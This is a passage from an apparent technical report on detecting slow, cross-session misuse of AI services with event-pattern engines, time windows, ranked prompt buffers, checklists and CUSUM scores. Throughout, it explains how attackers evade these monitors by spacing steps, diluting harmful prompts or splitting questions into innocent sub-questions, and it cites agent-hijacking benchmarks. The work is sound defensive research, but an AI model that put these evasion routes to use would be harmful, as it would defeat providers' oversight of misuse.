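The study also suggests that it matters where the errors fall. A neural network that had learned the patterns from examples scored 0.57 when the researchers replaced 5% of the labels at random, but 0.78 with the classifier's own 5% of errors. The two tests may have used different recordings, so the comparison is rough. With the classifier's errors, the network beat the exact automaton clearly on short recordings but by only 0.01 on the longest. Such a network needs thousands of labelled examples, and providers have few confirmed campaigns to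 train it on.

### Carrying probabilities through the pattern

A detector normally applies a threshold to each label and discards the confidence. Suppose it accepts labels above 0.6, and a pattern requires A, B and C in sequence. One account's events receive these labels with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and another's receive them with 0.65 each. The detector matches the pattern only for the second account, even though the first is more likely to have produced the sequence if the errors are independent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.41, compared with 0.65³ ≈ 0.27).

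Probabilistic CEP keeps the confidence scores. According to the survey *Probabilistic Complex Event Recognition* (Alevizos, Skarlatidis and colleagues, 2017), most such systems treat an uncertain stream as a set of possible histories. In each history, every event either happened or didn't. The probability of a pattern is the total probability of the histories that satisfy it.

Take the pattern A then B, with two possible A events at 0.6 each, followed by one possible B at 0.5. There are eight histories, and three satisfy the pattern:

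- only the first A, then B: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12
- only the second A, then B: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12
- both As, then B: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18

The total is 0.42. Adding up the two separate matches (0.3 each) would give 0.6, because it counts the third history twice.

Each additional event doubles the number of histories, so ten events produce 1,024. Engines avoid listing them all. One method builds partial matches and drops any whose probability falls below a limit, which is safe because multiplying by further probabilities can't raise that probability. For more complicated patterns, exact calculation becomes slow and systems have to approximate.

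Obtaining the probabilities is harder. Many of the systems in the survey assume that events are independent, which repeats the mistake in the 0.656 calculation. Some let an event depend on the one before it, but then somebody has to supply the conditional probabilities. The confidences also have to be calibrated, so that labels with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. A language model's confidences are not necessarily calibrated. In Pramod and colleagues' test, for example, some benign conversations received the maximum score.

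Even when a match is certain, the user may not be an attacker. Alevizos and colleagues call this pattern uncertainty, and a system can also represent it by giving the rule its own probability. When campaigns are rare, most accounts that match the sequence A, B, C would be innocent even if every label were right. Most of the automaton-based systems in the survey handle uncertain events but not uncertain patterns.

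PADUA, an exception to the usual design, lowers a match's probability when other events occur between the matched ones. That makes sense for a camera following a basketball game, but in misuse detection, an attacker could lower the probability of a match by doing ordinary work between the steps.

Results so far are discouraging. Han and colleagues also tried an automaton that carried the classifier's probabilities, but it performed poorly. In an earlier study by much the same team, *Toward Foundation Models for Online Complex Event Detection in CPS-IoT* (2025), a probabilistic automaton was only marginally better than an exact one. A provider might sensibly start by keeping the confidences in the event and using them to rank matches, without treating the result as a true probability.

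### Semantic event patterns over text

Researchers at Brown University have built sem_pattern, an operator that looks for sequences of events in free text. It is part of a stream-processing engine called VectraFlow, and *VectraFlow* (Chen, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it on hospital notes. A user might ask for patients who left hospital and had no follow-up within 30 days. The system turns this request into a formal pattern and writes a prompt for each event type, which the user can edit.

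A language model then reads each note and outputs typed, time-stamped events for that patient. An automaton checks whether those events complete the pattern. For each patient, it records the position reached, the events used and the time elapsed in every partial match. Because the two stages are separate, a reviewer can see whether a false match came from a misread note or a badly written rule.

In *Long-Horizon Semantic Complex Event Processing over Data and Event Streams with LLMs*, Liu describes a conversion that starts with two model calls. The first writes the pattern and names its events, and the second defines only those events. The compiler then checks for errors such as a missing time limit. The runtime can wait for late information, since a note processed today may describe something that happened days ago.

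The main test used 256 clinical notes and five patterns. The baseline gave a language model all of a patient's notes so far and asked whether the pattern had occurred. Both methods also had a retrieval version, which passed only the relevant passages to the model.

| Method | Tokens used | F1, GPT-4o-mini | F1, Qwen3-8B | F1, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 14.6 million | 0.675 | out of memory | out of memory |
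| Whole history with retrieval | 7.0 million | 0.787 | 0.721 | 0.812 |
| sem_pattern | 5.7 million | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.791 |
| sem_pattern with retrieval | 3.1 million | 0.848 | 0.862 | 0.822 |

sem_pattern clearly saves tokens, but its gain in accuracy varies. When both methods use retrieval, it is ahead by 0.14 with one model and by 0.01 with another. All three models tested are small and well behind current ones. The sensor team's earlier study supports the same division of labour, but it also used a weaker model than those now available. Given perfect activity labels, OpenAI's o3-mini could usually tell whether a pattern had occurred but was poor at identifying when. Current models may track long sequences much better, though rereading the history would still use more tokens.

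Events are also harder to detect in misuse than in these notes. Liu describes a benchmark of the same size, apparently the same one, in which a language model removed the relevant events from real notes and then added short passages implying the events to be found. Each passage was written to convey its event, whereas an attacker tries to hide the purpose of a request. Retrieval could make this worse, because Liu's filter keeps sentences that resemble the event definitions, and Liu acknowledges that a strict threshold may remove indirect mentions.

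Two other recent papers deal with different parts of the problem, though neither covers misuse. *Continuous Prompts* (2025) describes VectraFlow's other language-model operators, such as grouping and filtering, and how to trade accuracy for speed. In *Large Language Model Based Multi-Agent System Augmented Complex Event Processing Pipeline* (2025), Zeeshan, Kumar and colleagues use several cooperating language-model agents to process video, and found that adding agents increased the delay.

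### Tests on AI misuse

No one appears to have published a test of a CEP engine on AI misuse traffic, though providers may have run such tests privately. The case for CEP therefore rests on results from other fields and on studies of AI misuse that used other detectors.

Kekatos and colleagues ran the closest test. They used MonPoly, a program that checks a log against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. These rules can express much of what a CEP pattern can. They replayed recorded agent runs from three public collections, AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, and their main results come from the first two. In AgentDojo, planted instructions are meant to hijack an agent working for an honest user. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that seem harmless individually but end in a harmful action.

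The rules flagged the final harmful action in 71.8% of the STAC chains. In AgentDojo, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). About half of the successful AgentDojo attacks triggered a rule before the last harmful call, typically one call earlier. That might be enough time for an automatic block but not for a human reviewer.

The matching itself worked. Two other monitoring programs flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains. But the events lacked information that some rules need. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so a rule such as "no deletion without an earlier approval" fires on every deletion. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have reached the same verdicts. These results therefore provide little evidence about the value of matching sequences, even within one run, and the test didn't link runs into campaigns.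 The recordings also lack time stamps, so the team couldn't use them to test rules with a time limit.

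## Time windows and evidence that outlasts them

Most patterns need a time limit. Without one, an engine would have to keep every partial match indefinitely, and it could match a question about a network in January with a file transfer in June. The pattern in the five-event example therefore requires A, B and C to occur within 24 hours. Whether an engine finds that pattern depends on how it divides up time.

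### Four types of window

Tumbling windows have a fixed length, and each one starts when the previous one ends. According to *Windows*, a page of Apache Flink's documentation, a window includes its start time but not its end time. If 24-hour tumbling windows start at hour 0, then A1, A2, B1 and B2 fall in the first window and C1, at hour 26, falls in the second. Neither window contains all three types, so the engine misses the pattern.

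Hopping windows also have a fixed length, but they overlap because each starts before the last one ends. If a 24-hour window starts every two hours, the window from hour 2 to hour 26 contains A2 but just excludes C1. The next one, from hour 4 to hour 28, contains C1 but not A2, so the engine misses the pattern again. If a window starts every hour, the one from hour 3 to hour 27 contains A2, B1, B2 and C1, and the engine finds the pattern.

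A sliding window has no timetable. As Microsoft's *Examine the Azure Stream Analytics windowing functions* explains, the engine produces a result whenever an event enters or leaves the window. When C1 arrives, the engine looks back 24 hours and finds A2, B1 and B2. A2 and C1 are 23 hours apart, so they fit. (Names differ between systems. Flink's *Windows* page uses "sliding" for what Microsoft calls "hopping".)

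A session window groups events until a set period passes without activity. Despite its name, it can cover many separate conversations. If the limit is 12 hours, the 15-hour gap between B1 and B2 closes the window before B2 occurs, so the engine misses the pattern.

| Window | Contents of the windows that matter | Pattern found? |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbling, 24 hours | A1, A2, B1, B2 / C1 | No |
| Hopping, 24 hours, every 2 hours | A2, B1, B2 / B1, B2, C1 | No |
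| Hopping, 24 hours, every hour | A2, B1, B2, C1 | Yes |
| Sliding, 24 hours | A2, B1, B2, C1 | Yes |
| Session, 12-hour gap | A1, A2, B1 / B2, C1 | No |

Session windows are an odd choice for detecting misuse because detection depends on what else the user does. One unrelated request at hour 12 would have bridged the gap and put all five events in the same window. If an account were busy around the clock, its window would never close, which Microsoft's version prevents with a maximum duration.

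A tumbling window usually misses a pattern that lasts almost as long as the window. Suppose a pattern takes *s* hours from its first event to its last and starts at a random time. It fits in a tumbling window of *W* hours only if it starts in the window's first *W* − *s* hours, which has probability 1 − *s*/*W*. With a 24-hour window, a 23-hour pattern fits about 4% of the time, a 12-hour pattern 50%, and a one-hour pattern about 96%.

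When hopping windows last *W* hours and start every *h* hours, the last window to start before a pattern begins has been open for less than *h* hours and has more than *W* − *h* hours left. The engine is therefore sure to catch any pattern that spans up to *W* − *h* hours. With a 24-hour window, that is 22 hours for a two-hour hop and 23 for a one-hour hop. A longer pattern of *s* hours, up to *W*, fits in a window with probability (*W* − *s*)/*h*, so a 23-hour pattern has an even chance of being caught with a two-hour hop.

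Starting long windows at short intervals is resource-intensive because the engine copies each event into every window that covers it. Apache Flink's *Streaming Analytics* warns that 24-hour windows starting every 15 minutes copy each event into 96 windows. With 48-hour windows that start every 24 hours, each event is copied only twice, and every pattern of up to 24 hours still fits inside at least one window. The engine then has to check the 24-hour limit on each match.

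Fixed window boundaries are also predictable. Flink's daily windows begin at midnight UTC unless the defender sets an offset, so an attacker could put steps on either side of midnight. *The Dataflow Model*, a 2015 Google paper on stream processing by Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues, mentions shifting each key's windows by a random amount to spread the computing load. These random shifts would also make the boundaries harder to guess.

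CEP engines can avoid timetables by timing each partial match separately. In Flink's pattern library, A1 would start a timer that expires at hour 25, and A2 would start another that expires at hour 27, late enough to include C1. *eSPICE* (Slo, Bhowmik and Rothermel, 2019) describes a similar option, in which an event that meets some condition opens a window.

The system also drops events when they arrive faster than the engine can process them. It learns from past detections which event types, at which positions in a window, tend to complete a pattern, and it drops the others first. This method suits stock market or football data better than misuse detection, where attackers choose when each step happens.

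### Events that arrive late

An engine can also make mistakes when events arrive late. Akidau and colleagues distinguish event time, when something happened, from processing time, when the system processes it. The two are close for a request to a hosted model, because the provider receives the request as the user makes it. Records from elsewhere can take longer, for example when an agent on a customer's own machine uploads its log of tool calls in batches.

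Suppose the provider recognises A2 from such a log, which arrives at hour 27, an hour after C1. If the engine orders events by arrival, A2 comes after C1. The only A before C1 is A1, which is 25 hours older than C1, so there is no match. Ordering by event time puts A2 back at hour 3 and restores the match, provided the engine still accepts an event that old.

The engine uses a watermark, which is a marker in the stream indicating that all events up to a time *t* have probably arrived. In a simple scheme, the watermark stays a fixed delay behind the latest event time seen. Apache Flink's pattern library buffers events, sorts them by event time, and processes them when the watermark passes them. It doesn't process events that arrive behind the watermark, but it can send them to a separate stream.

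With a delay of two hours, the watermark is at about hour 25 when the log arrives, so A2 is far too late. With a delay of 30 hours, the engine accepts A2 but doesn't process C1 until about hour 56. By then, the file may have been gone for more than a day.

No fixed delay avoids this trade-off. Akidau and colleagues give the example of people who watch downloaded videos on their phones in the wilderness. The phones can't report what was watched until they reconnect, which could be at any time. A provider has the same problem with an agent's log, and an attacker may also hold the log back on purpose.

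One slow source can also delay detection across the others. In Flink, a step that combines several streams uses the earliest of their watermarks, according to Apache Flink's *Timely Stream Processing*. A provider that combined live requests with customers' uploaded logs might therefore have to wait for the slowest log before detecting misuse in any of them. It would do better to match live requests immediately and add the logs in a second pass.

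Akidau and colleagues similarly recommend producing a result early and revising it when more data arrive. For the pattern A, B, C, late events can only add matches. But if the pattern is "deletion without an earlier approval", a late record of the approval makes the alert wrong, and the engine has to retract it. A provider that suspends accounts automatically should therefore wait longer when a pattern depends on something not having happened.

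Event time also lets investigators replay old logs when they learn of a new type of campaign. They can run its pattern over months of records and get the same matches however fast the replay runs. The timestamps have to be trustworthy, though, and an attacker controls the clock on their own machine, so the provider should also record when uploaded logs arrive.

### Why slow and diluted campaigns defeat any fixed window

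Even with perfect time stamps, a window can't contain a pattern longer than the window. An intruder who takes ten days to do A, B and C escapes a 24-hour limit, perhaps without knowing it exists.

A longer window would catch the intruder, but it would also flag honest users more often. Suppose an administrator makes each of the three types of request about once every 30 days, at random and independently. The probability that all three occur, in any order, is about 1 in 28,000 for a given day, 1 in 110 for a given week, and 1 in 4 for a given 30-day period. Requiring the right order would lower these probabilities, but they would still grow with the window.

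A window can instead contain a fixed number of events, such as an account's last 30 requests. An attacker can't evade this type of window by waiting, but can evade it by sending ordinary requests between the steps of an attack. If 30 or more ordinary requests separate each step from the next, no window contains two steps. An automated agent can send that many in minutes.

A campaign can escape a time window of any size if it is slow or diluted enough. To catch such campaigns, a detector has to keep some evidence from requests after they leave the window. It can store a selection of the requests themselves, or reduce them to a checklist or a single number.

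### Keeping the most suspicious requests

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested the idea of keeping a selection. (The paper's original title was *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.) They first built a set of questions called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more harmful. The researchers kept a question only if it passed three filters:

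- several strong models that were willing to answer it agreed on the answer
- Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused it
- weak models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts.

About 1% of the candidate questions survived, leaving 50 on biology. The researchers made another 15 on cybersecurity. Splitting the biology questions into innocent-looking sub-questions helped attackers considerably. On its own, a weak model did about as well as guessing, but it got about half the questions right when it could put sub-questions to GPT-5. GPT-5 almost never answered the original questions.

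In the first detection test, a classifier had to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, looking at each prompt alone. Sub-questions from BSD counted as harmful, and those from WMDP counted as benign because leading models readily answer them. The results are given as AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

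Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.60 on the sub-questions, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into answering the harmful question itself. Fine-tuning the classifier on a fifth of the data raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. Even after training on examples of this attack, it ranked a harmful sub-question below a benign one about a quarter of the time.

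The "benign" prompts in this test are fragments of questions about hazardous biology. They are harder to distinguish from misuse than everyday traffic would be, so the results give little indication of how many ordinary users the classifier would flag.

The second test judged whole simulated users, each of whom had sent between 10 and 400 prompts. Benign users sent only benign prompts, while harmful users sent a mixture of benign and harmful ones. The simplest defence was a rolling window, in which a model read the user's most recent prompts, up to 30 of them. It worked well when at least one in ten of an attacker's prompts was harmful, but it failed when the attacker added enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out of the window.

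The better defence was a ranked buffer. The fine-tuned Llama Guard scores every prompt, and the system keeps each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old they are. With each new prompt, a model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is harmful. Fine-tuned Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.79 when judging the buffer, compared with 0.76 when judging single prompts. For Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86.

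The pairs compare different units, since the lower figure in each is for prompts and the higher one is for users. A model should improve somewhat when it has 30 prompts to analyze instead of one. But the larger model gained much more from the buffer, which suggests that it was better at identifying how the prompts were related.

A rough calculation shows how much a buffer gains by keeping a user's 30 highest-scoring prompts instead of the last 30. If the scores of harmful and benign prompts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.76 means that the harmful curve is about one standard deviation higher. When a user has sent 400 prompts, ten of them harmful, the 30 highest-scoring prompts would include about three of the ten on average, while the last 30 would include fewer than one. When the user has sent 4,000 prompts, ten of them harmful, the 30 highest-scoring prompts would also include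 fewer than one. An attacker can therefore still get past a buffer of fixed size by diluting the harmful prompts, but needs roughly ten times as many benign prompts to do so.

The buffer also produced many false positives. When Brown and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful cases, only 13 to 19% of the buffer's flags were correct. The paper lists the other 81 to 87% as a false positive rate, but this is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of benign users who were flagged. Calculating the share of benign users flagged would require knowing how many of the simulated users were attackers.

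The buffer's precision (the share of flags that are correct) stayed about the same as harmful prompts became rarer, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4,000, while precision for single prompts fell to almost zero. The paper emphasises this result, but the steady precision may mostly reflect the share of attackers in the sample. If users sent at most 400 prompts, as in the main test, about 90% of the "harmful" users would have sent no harmful prompts at the 1 in 4,000 rate, so no detector could have found them from their prompts.

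All the detecting models are from 2024 and are far behind current ones. The researchers chose 30 prompts partly because they assumed that the defender's model could read only about 32,000 tokens, and today's models can read much more. Selection can still help when everything fits easily, as in CSTM-Bench, where the buffer reader did better than the full-log reader.

Ranked buffers also require fairly little computation. If an account's scores don't drift, its 4,000th prompt has less than a 1% chance of entering the buffer, and the buffer changes only about 180 times over all 4,000 prompts. A provider could skip running the second model whenever the buffer stays the same.

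The method depends on harmful prompts looking at least slightly worse than benign ones. If no single step of a campaign looks worse than a benign prompt, ranking prompts by harmfulness is no better than choosing them at random.

### Retrieving related requests and keeping a checklist

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption by selecting requests for relevance. For each new request, the system retrieves earlier ones that seem to serve the same goal, and a classifier judges them together.

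Ordinary text search doesn't work well for this, because it matches requests by topic, and one project can span several topics. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, which share little vocabulary. The researchers therefore trained a small model, with 22 million parameters, to place sub-questions of the same hidden task close together. It found related sub-questions better than much larger general-purpose models, including for tasks it hadn't seen in training. It also had the best recall of harmful requests among the trained retrievers they tested.

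Retrieval can bring back a request that looked innocent at the time, which a ranked buffer would have discarded. But it requires the provider to keep every request in searchable form, which may conflict with its data retention rules.

*Magnet* keeps a checklist instead. Experts list the components that each type of harmful project needs. For phishing, these might include a form that captures passwords, code that sends emails and a template for the message. After each session, the system ticks the components the model produced. It never removes a tick, and it flags the user once they have a set fraction of the components for any one type of project.

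Extra benign sessions and repeated requests add no ticks to the checklist, so diluting the history with them doesn't help the attacker. But in the paper's tests, a detector that compressed the history into a limited memory became worse at telling attacks from benign use when either was added. The checklist also records what the user received instead of what they said they wanted, which makes cover stories less useful.

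If the ticks on a checklist never expire, honest users will fill it in too. Suppose a web developer has a 10% chance each month of producing each of four components, independently. The chance of having produced all four is 1 in 10,000 after one month and about 27% after a year. A defender could let ticks expire after a few months, but that would bring back a time window, which slow campaigns can escape.

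### Running scores and CUSUM

The most compact record of an account's past is a decayed score, a single number that rises with each suspicious request and shrinks steadily with time. Suppose each suspicious request adds 1, the score halves every seven days, and the alarm goes off at 3. An account that makes one suspicious request a day sets off the alarm on the fourth day, but an account that makes one a week never does, because its score stays below 2.

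A decayed score has no window boundary for a campaign to straddle, and ordinary requests don't lower it. However, busy accounts can build up high scores from false positives alone. If a company's staff send 500 requests a day and the classifier wrongly marks 1% of them as suspicious, the score settles at around 50. The provider would need a much higher threshold for this account, which would also make an attacker inside it harder to detect.

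CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, allows for this by also counting ordinary requests. E. S. Page published the method in 1954 to detect when a stream of measurements has shifted. After each request, the detector updates a score *S* by the rule

*S* = max(0, *S* + *x*)

where *x* is positive for a suspicious request and negative for an ordinary one. It raises an alarm when *S* reaches a set level. Ideally, *x* is the logarithm of the request's likelihood ratio, so CUSUM is the running total described earlier with a floor at zero.

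The floor keeps the score from falling below zero, so users can't build up credit. Without it, 10,000 ordinary requests at −0.05 each would take the score down to −500, and a hijacked account could then misbehave for a long time before anyone noticed.

The rule is also equivalent to a window with a flexible start, because *S* equals the largest total over all possible starting points up to now (*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). The detector therefore doesn't need a preset campaign length. The last time the score was at zero is a standard estimate of when the change began (*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, 2026), so a human reviewer could start reading there.

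Suppose a suspicious request adds 0.4, which is about the logarithm of the ratio of 1.5 used earlier, any other request subtracts 0.05, and the alarm is at 3. If one request in five is suspicious, each group of five changes the score by

0.4 − 4 × 0.05 = +0.2

and the alarm goes off after about 70 requests. If one in ten is suspicious, each group of ten changes it by

0.4 − 9 × 0.05 = −0.05

so the score drops back to zero before each suspicious request and never passes 0.4. The break-even point is one suspicious request in nine.

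The suspicious requests must be evenly spaced for the alarm never to go off. If each request instead has a one-in-ten chance of being suspicious, several will sometimes come close together and set off the alarm, after roughly 1,000 requests on average. *Many Steps into One* (2026) disputes an earlier claim that the delay is infinite in such cases.

Honest users can also make several suspicious requests close together by chance. The weights of +0.4 and −0.05 are right for distinguishing attackers who make about 13% suspicious requests from honest users who make about 9%. By a rough calculation, such an honest user would set off the alarm about once every 2,000 requests, which is too often for accounts that send thousands. Raising the alarm level to 6 would increase the interval between these false alarms to tens of thousands of requests, but the user with one suspicious request in five would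 set off the alarm after about 145 requests instead of 70. Some users, such as security testers, may consistently make suspicious requests at a rate above the break-even point, and CUSUM would flag them as reliably as attackers.

The usual argument for CUSUM is that no other rule detects a change faster for the same rate of false alarms. *SafeDream* (2026), which applies CUSUM to the turns of a single conversation, cites a 1986 proof of this, which assumes that the defender knows how the scores behave before and after the change. But an honest user's work changes when they start a new project, and an attacker can adapt. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes relative to what the recent past predicts, and notes that fixed baselines may not suit agents that drift or face adaptive inputs.

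*SafeDream* also runs a check that uses more compute when the score is high but below the alarm level. A cross-session detector could do the same by having a large model read an account's recent history only when the account's score reaches, say, 2.

### What each method forgets

Any method that keeps less than the full record will miss campaigns that depend on what it discards.

| Method | What it keeps for each account | What it forgets | Campaigns it tends to miss |
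|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered pattern with a 24-hour limit | Partial matches less than 24 hours old | Partial matches that run out of time | Steps spread over several days |
| Decayed score | One number and the time of its last update | Types and order, and gradually the past | Suspicious steps that are far apart in time |
| CUSUM | One number | Types and order, and everything before the last return to zero | Suspicious steps among many ordinary ones |
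| Ranked buffer | The 30 highest-scoring requests | All lower-scoring requests | Steps that look harmless individually |
| Checklist | One tick for each component | Order, timing and number of requests | Projects whose components aren't on the list |

In the five-event example, if every event counts as suspicious and the account makes no other requests, CUSUM reaches 5 × 0.4 = 2 and raises no alarm. It would reach the same score if the file transfer came first. A ranked buffer holds all five requests, but the BSD version sorts them by score, so the model that reads them can't determine their order unless the buffer also keeps their time stamps. A checklist records that the user has had help with all three steps, but not whether the steps took a day or a year. Only the ordered pattern recognises the sequence, and it would have found no match if C1 had come at hour 28 instead of 26.

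Waiting between steps lets an attacker evade the ordered pattern and lowers a decayed score, but it does not affect CUSUM. Adding ordinary requests lowers the CUSUM score, but it does not evade the decayed score or an ordered pattern whose selection strategy lets it skip irrelevant events. Running several of these methods together therefore forces an attacker to do both, so a campaign takes more time and effort. It also produces more false alarms, unless the provider requires two of the methods to agree.

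A provider can also feed the output of one method into another. Flink's pattern library normally discards a partial match when its time runs out, but can output it instead. The provider could treat "A, then B, but no C within 24 hours" as a new, weakly suspicious event and add it to the account's score. An intruder who spread the three steps over ten days might then leave one or two such traces. But an administrator who looked up a network layout, fixed a stored password and did nothing further would also leave one, so the provider would first have to measure how often honest accounts leave patterns unfinished.

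## Matching sequences of events

The pattern in the five-event example has three event types, an order and a time limit. CEP languages provide a small set of operators for writing this pattern and more complicated ones. The author of a pattern also has to decide how freely the engine may skip events. Depending on that choice, the engine can find two matches, one match or none in the same five events.

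### The operators

In this table, A, B and C are again requests about a network's layout, stored credentials and sending a file to an outside address.

| Operator | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | A, then B | A credentials request that comes after a question about the network |
| Conjunction | A and B | Both requests, in either order |
| Disjunction | B or D | Help with stored credentials, or help with resetting a password (D) |
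| Repetition | One or more B | Any number of credentials requests |
| Negation | B, then C, with no approval in between | A file transfer that nobody approved after the credentials request |
| Condition | B, then C, on the same host | A transfer from the machine whose credentials the user asked about |
| Time limit | A, then B, within 24 hours | A credentials request at most a day after the network question |

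*GRETA* (Poppe, Lei and colleagues, 2017) defines a sequence as events whose times strictly increase, so two requests with the same time stamp can't form one. GTG-1002's automated attacks often sent several requests per second, so a log that recorded only whole seconds would lose the order of many steps.

CEP papers call repetition "Kleene plus" and write it B+ for an event B. It is useful for detecting bulk misuse such as distillation. A pattern can also repeat a group of steps. For example, lateral movement can be described as several repetitions of "find a machine, then log in to it". Not every engine allows this. According to Alevizos and colleagues, SASE can repeat only single events and has no disjunction.

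Negation lets a pattern require that an event didn't happen, as in the shoplifting query. If the missing event would come last, such as the approval of a file transfer, the engine can't report a match until the time for it has run out. Apache Flink's pattern library therefore rejects a pattern that ends in a negation unless it has a time limit. Alevizos and colleagues prove that their own automata similarly can't combine negation freely with the other operators unless the pattern has a window.

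A condition on one event, such as a threshold on its label's confidence, takes little computation to check. A condition that links events, such as B and C having the same host, requires the engine to store an attribute of B until C arrives. Some engines support only the simplest linking condition, which is that all the events have the same value for an attribute.

### The example pattern in EQL

EQL (Event Query Language) is a language for searching logs from the software company Elastic. The example pattern takes four lines:

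```
sequence by account with maxspan=24h
  [ request where label == "A" ]
  [ request where label == "B" ]
  [ request where label == "C" ]
```

In the first line, `sequence` means that the events must occur in the listed order, `by account` means that they must all share the same account, and `maxspan=24h` means that the last must come within 24 hours of the first. Each of the other lines describes one event. `request` is the category of the log record, and the part after `where` is a condition on the record's attributes, here the label that a classifier gave it.

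A defender could add the line `![ approval where true ]` before the last line to exclude transfers that somebody approved. The exclamation mark means that no such event may occur at that point. Elastic's *EQL syntax reference* also describes an `until` clause, which cancels a partial match when a certain event occurs. In its example, Windows reuses the ID numbers of finished programs, so two unrelated programs can look like one. An AI provider has the same problem when a company passes an account to a new employee. Without an `until` clause, the engine could combine one employee's A with another's B and C.

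EQL searches stored events, so a provider would have to run this query repeatedly, whereas Flink could keep an equivalent pattern as a standing query. EQL also doesn't find every possible match, because Elastic says that doing so would be "too slow and costly for large event data sets".

### How an automaton finds the pattern

Many engines turn a pattern into an automaton. The automaton for A, B, C has one waiting state for each event and a final state that means the pattern is complete.

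*Efficient Detection of Complex Event Patterns Using Lazy Chain Automata* (Kolchinsky and Schuster, 2016) describes how the engine runs one copy of the automaton for each partial match. Each copy stores the events it has used so far. When an event fits a copy's next step, the engine makes a new copy that stores the event and advances to that step. The old copy stays where it is, because a later event of the same type might lead to another match. The engine deletes a copy when its time limit passes.

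On the five-event example, the engine does the following:

| Hour | Event | What the engine does | Partial matches afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | Starts a partial match that expires at hour 25 | A1 |
| 3 | A2 | Starts another that expires at hour 27 | A1; A2 |
| 5 | B1 | Extends copies of both | A1; A2; A1 B1; A2 B1 |
| 20 | B2 | Extends copies of A1 and A2 | A1; A2; A1 B1; A2 B1; A1 B2; A2 B2 |
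| 25 | None | Deletes the three that start with A1 | A2; A2 B1; A2 B2 |
| 26 | C1 | Reports A2 B1 C1 and A2 B2 C1 | A2; A2 B1; A2 B2 |
| 27 | None | Deletes the rest | None |

The engine keeps three partial matches after C1 because another file transfer could still arrive before hour 27. (Kolchinsky and Schuster's own example has the same order of events, but they all fall within the time limit, so it produces four matches.)

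If the pattern included the approval line and somebody approved the work at hour 22, the engine would delete the four partial matches that had already reached B. Only the partial matches A1 and A2 would remain, so C1 would not complete a match. If a new credentials request came after the approval, the engine would start waiting for C again.

### Selection strategies

The engine in this trace used skip-till-any-match, which lets it skip any event, including one that fits. He, Barman and Naughton (2013), in *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing*, define a match under this strategy as any selection of events that has the right types in the right order and fits in the time window. Two other strategies give different results on the same stream with the same 24-hour limit:

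| Strategy | What the engine may skip | Name in Flink | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-till-any-match | Any event | `followedByAny` | A2 B1 C1 and A2 B2 C1 |
| Skip-till-next-match | Only events that don't fit the next step | `followedBy` | A2 B1 C1 |
| Strict contiguity | Nothing | `next` | None |

Under skip-till-next-match, the partial matches that start with A1 and A2 both take B1, the first B after each of them. Both then need a C, but only the one that starts with A2 is still active when C1 arrives. Under strict contiguity, the match that starts with A1 fails because the next event is A2 instead of a B. The match that starts with A2 takes B1 but fails when B2 arrives instead of a C. Alibaba Cloud documents how to write the same options in its version of MATCH_RECOGNIZE, an SQL command for finding sequences of rows.

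Papers define skip-till-next-match differently, and the differences can determine whether an alarm goes off. *Foundations of Complex Event Processing* (Bucchi, Grez and colleagues, 2018) calls the strategy "usually underspecified". In the table, the engine takes the next suitable event from each starting event. Suppose an engine instead keeps one match for each final event, prefers the earliest events, and checks the time limit last. It would choose A1 B1 C1, reject it because it spans 25 hours, and report nothing.

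Engines also differ in whether they reuse events after a match. *CORE* (Bucchi, Grez and colleagues, 2022) compared its own engine with four others and had to set all of them to discard every earlier event after each match, because Esper and SASE offered no other option. Even then, all the engines gave different results on queries that grouped events by an attribute. Cross-session patterns nearly always group events by account or another key, so a provider should run a few small test streams through an engine and check the results by hand before relying on it.

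Strict contiguity is a poor choice for detecting campaigns mixed with ordinary work, because a single unrelated request between two steps prevents a match. If the engine doesn't group events by account first, another customer's request between the steps also prevents a match.

Skip-till-next-match works for a plain sequence such as A, then B, then C. Taking the earliest B leaves the most time for a C, so if any match starts with a given A, the engine will find one. But it can fail when a condition links two events. Suppose the pattern requires B and C to be on the same host. If B1 concerns one server, B2 concerns another, and C1 sends a file from the second, a partial match that already contains B1 can't use C1, and the engine misses the pattern. Negation causes a similar problem. Suppose the pattern requires that nobody approves the work between B and C. If somebody approves it after B1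 but before B2, the approval cancels the partial match with B1, and the engine never tries B2.

Skip-till-any-match finds the pattern in both cases, so it is the safest strategy for detecting misuse. However, it reports many overlapping matches for the same activity, so a provider would do better to give reviewers one alert per account, with a list of the relevant events, than one alert per match.

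### How partial matches multiply

Skip-till-any-match can also take a lot of memory and computation. If 100 events of type A come before 100 of type B, an engine holds 100 × 100 = 10,000 partial matches that have reached B, even if no C ever arrives. In general, if an account produces *n* events of each type, the number of partial matches that have reached step *k* can grow as *n*ᵏ.

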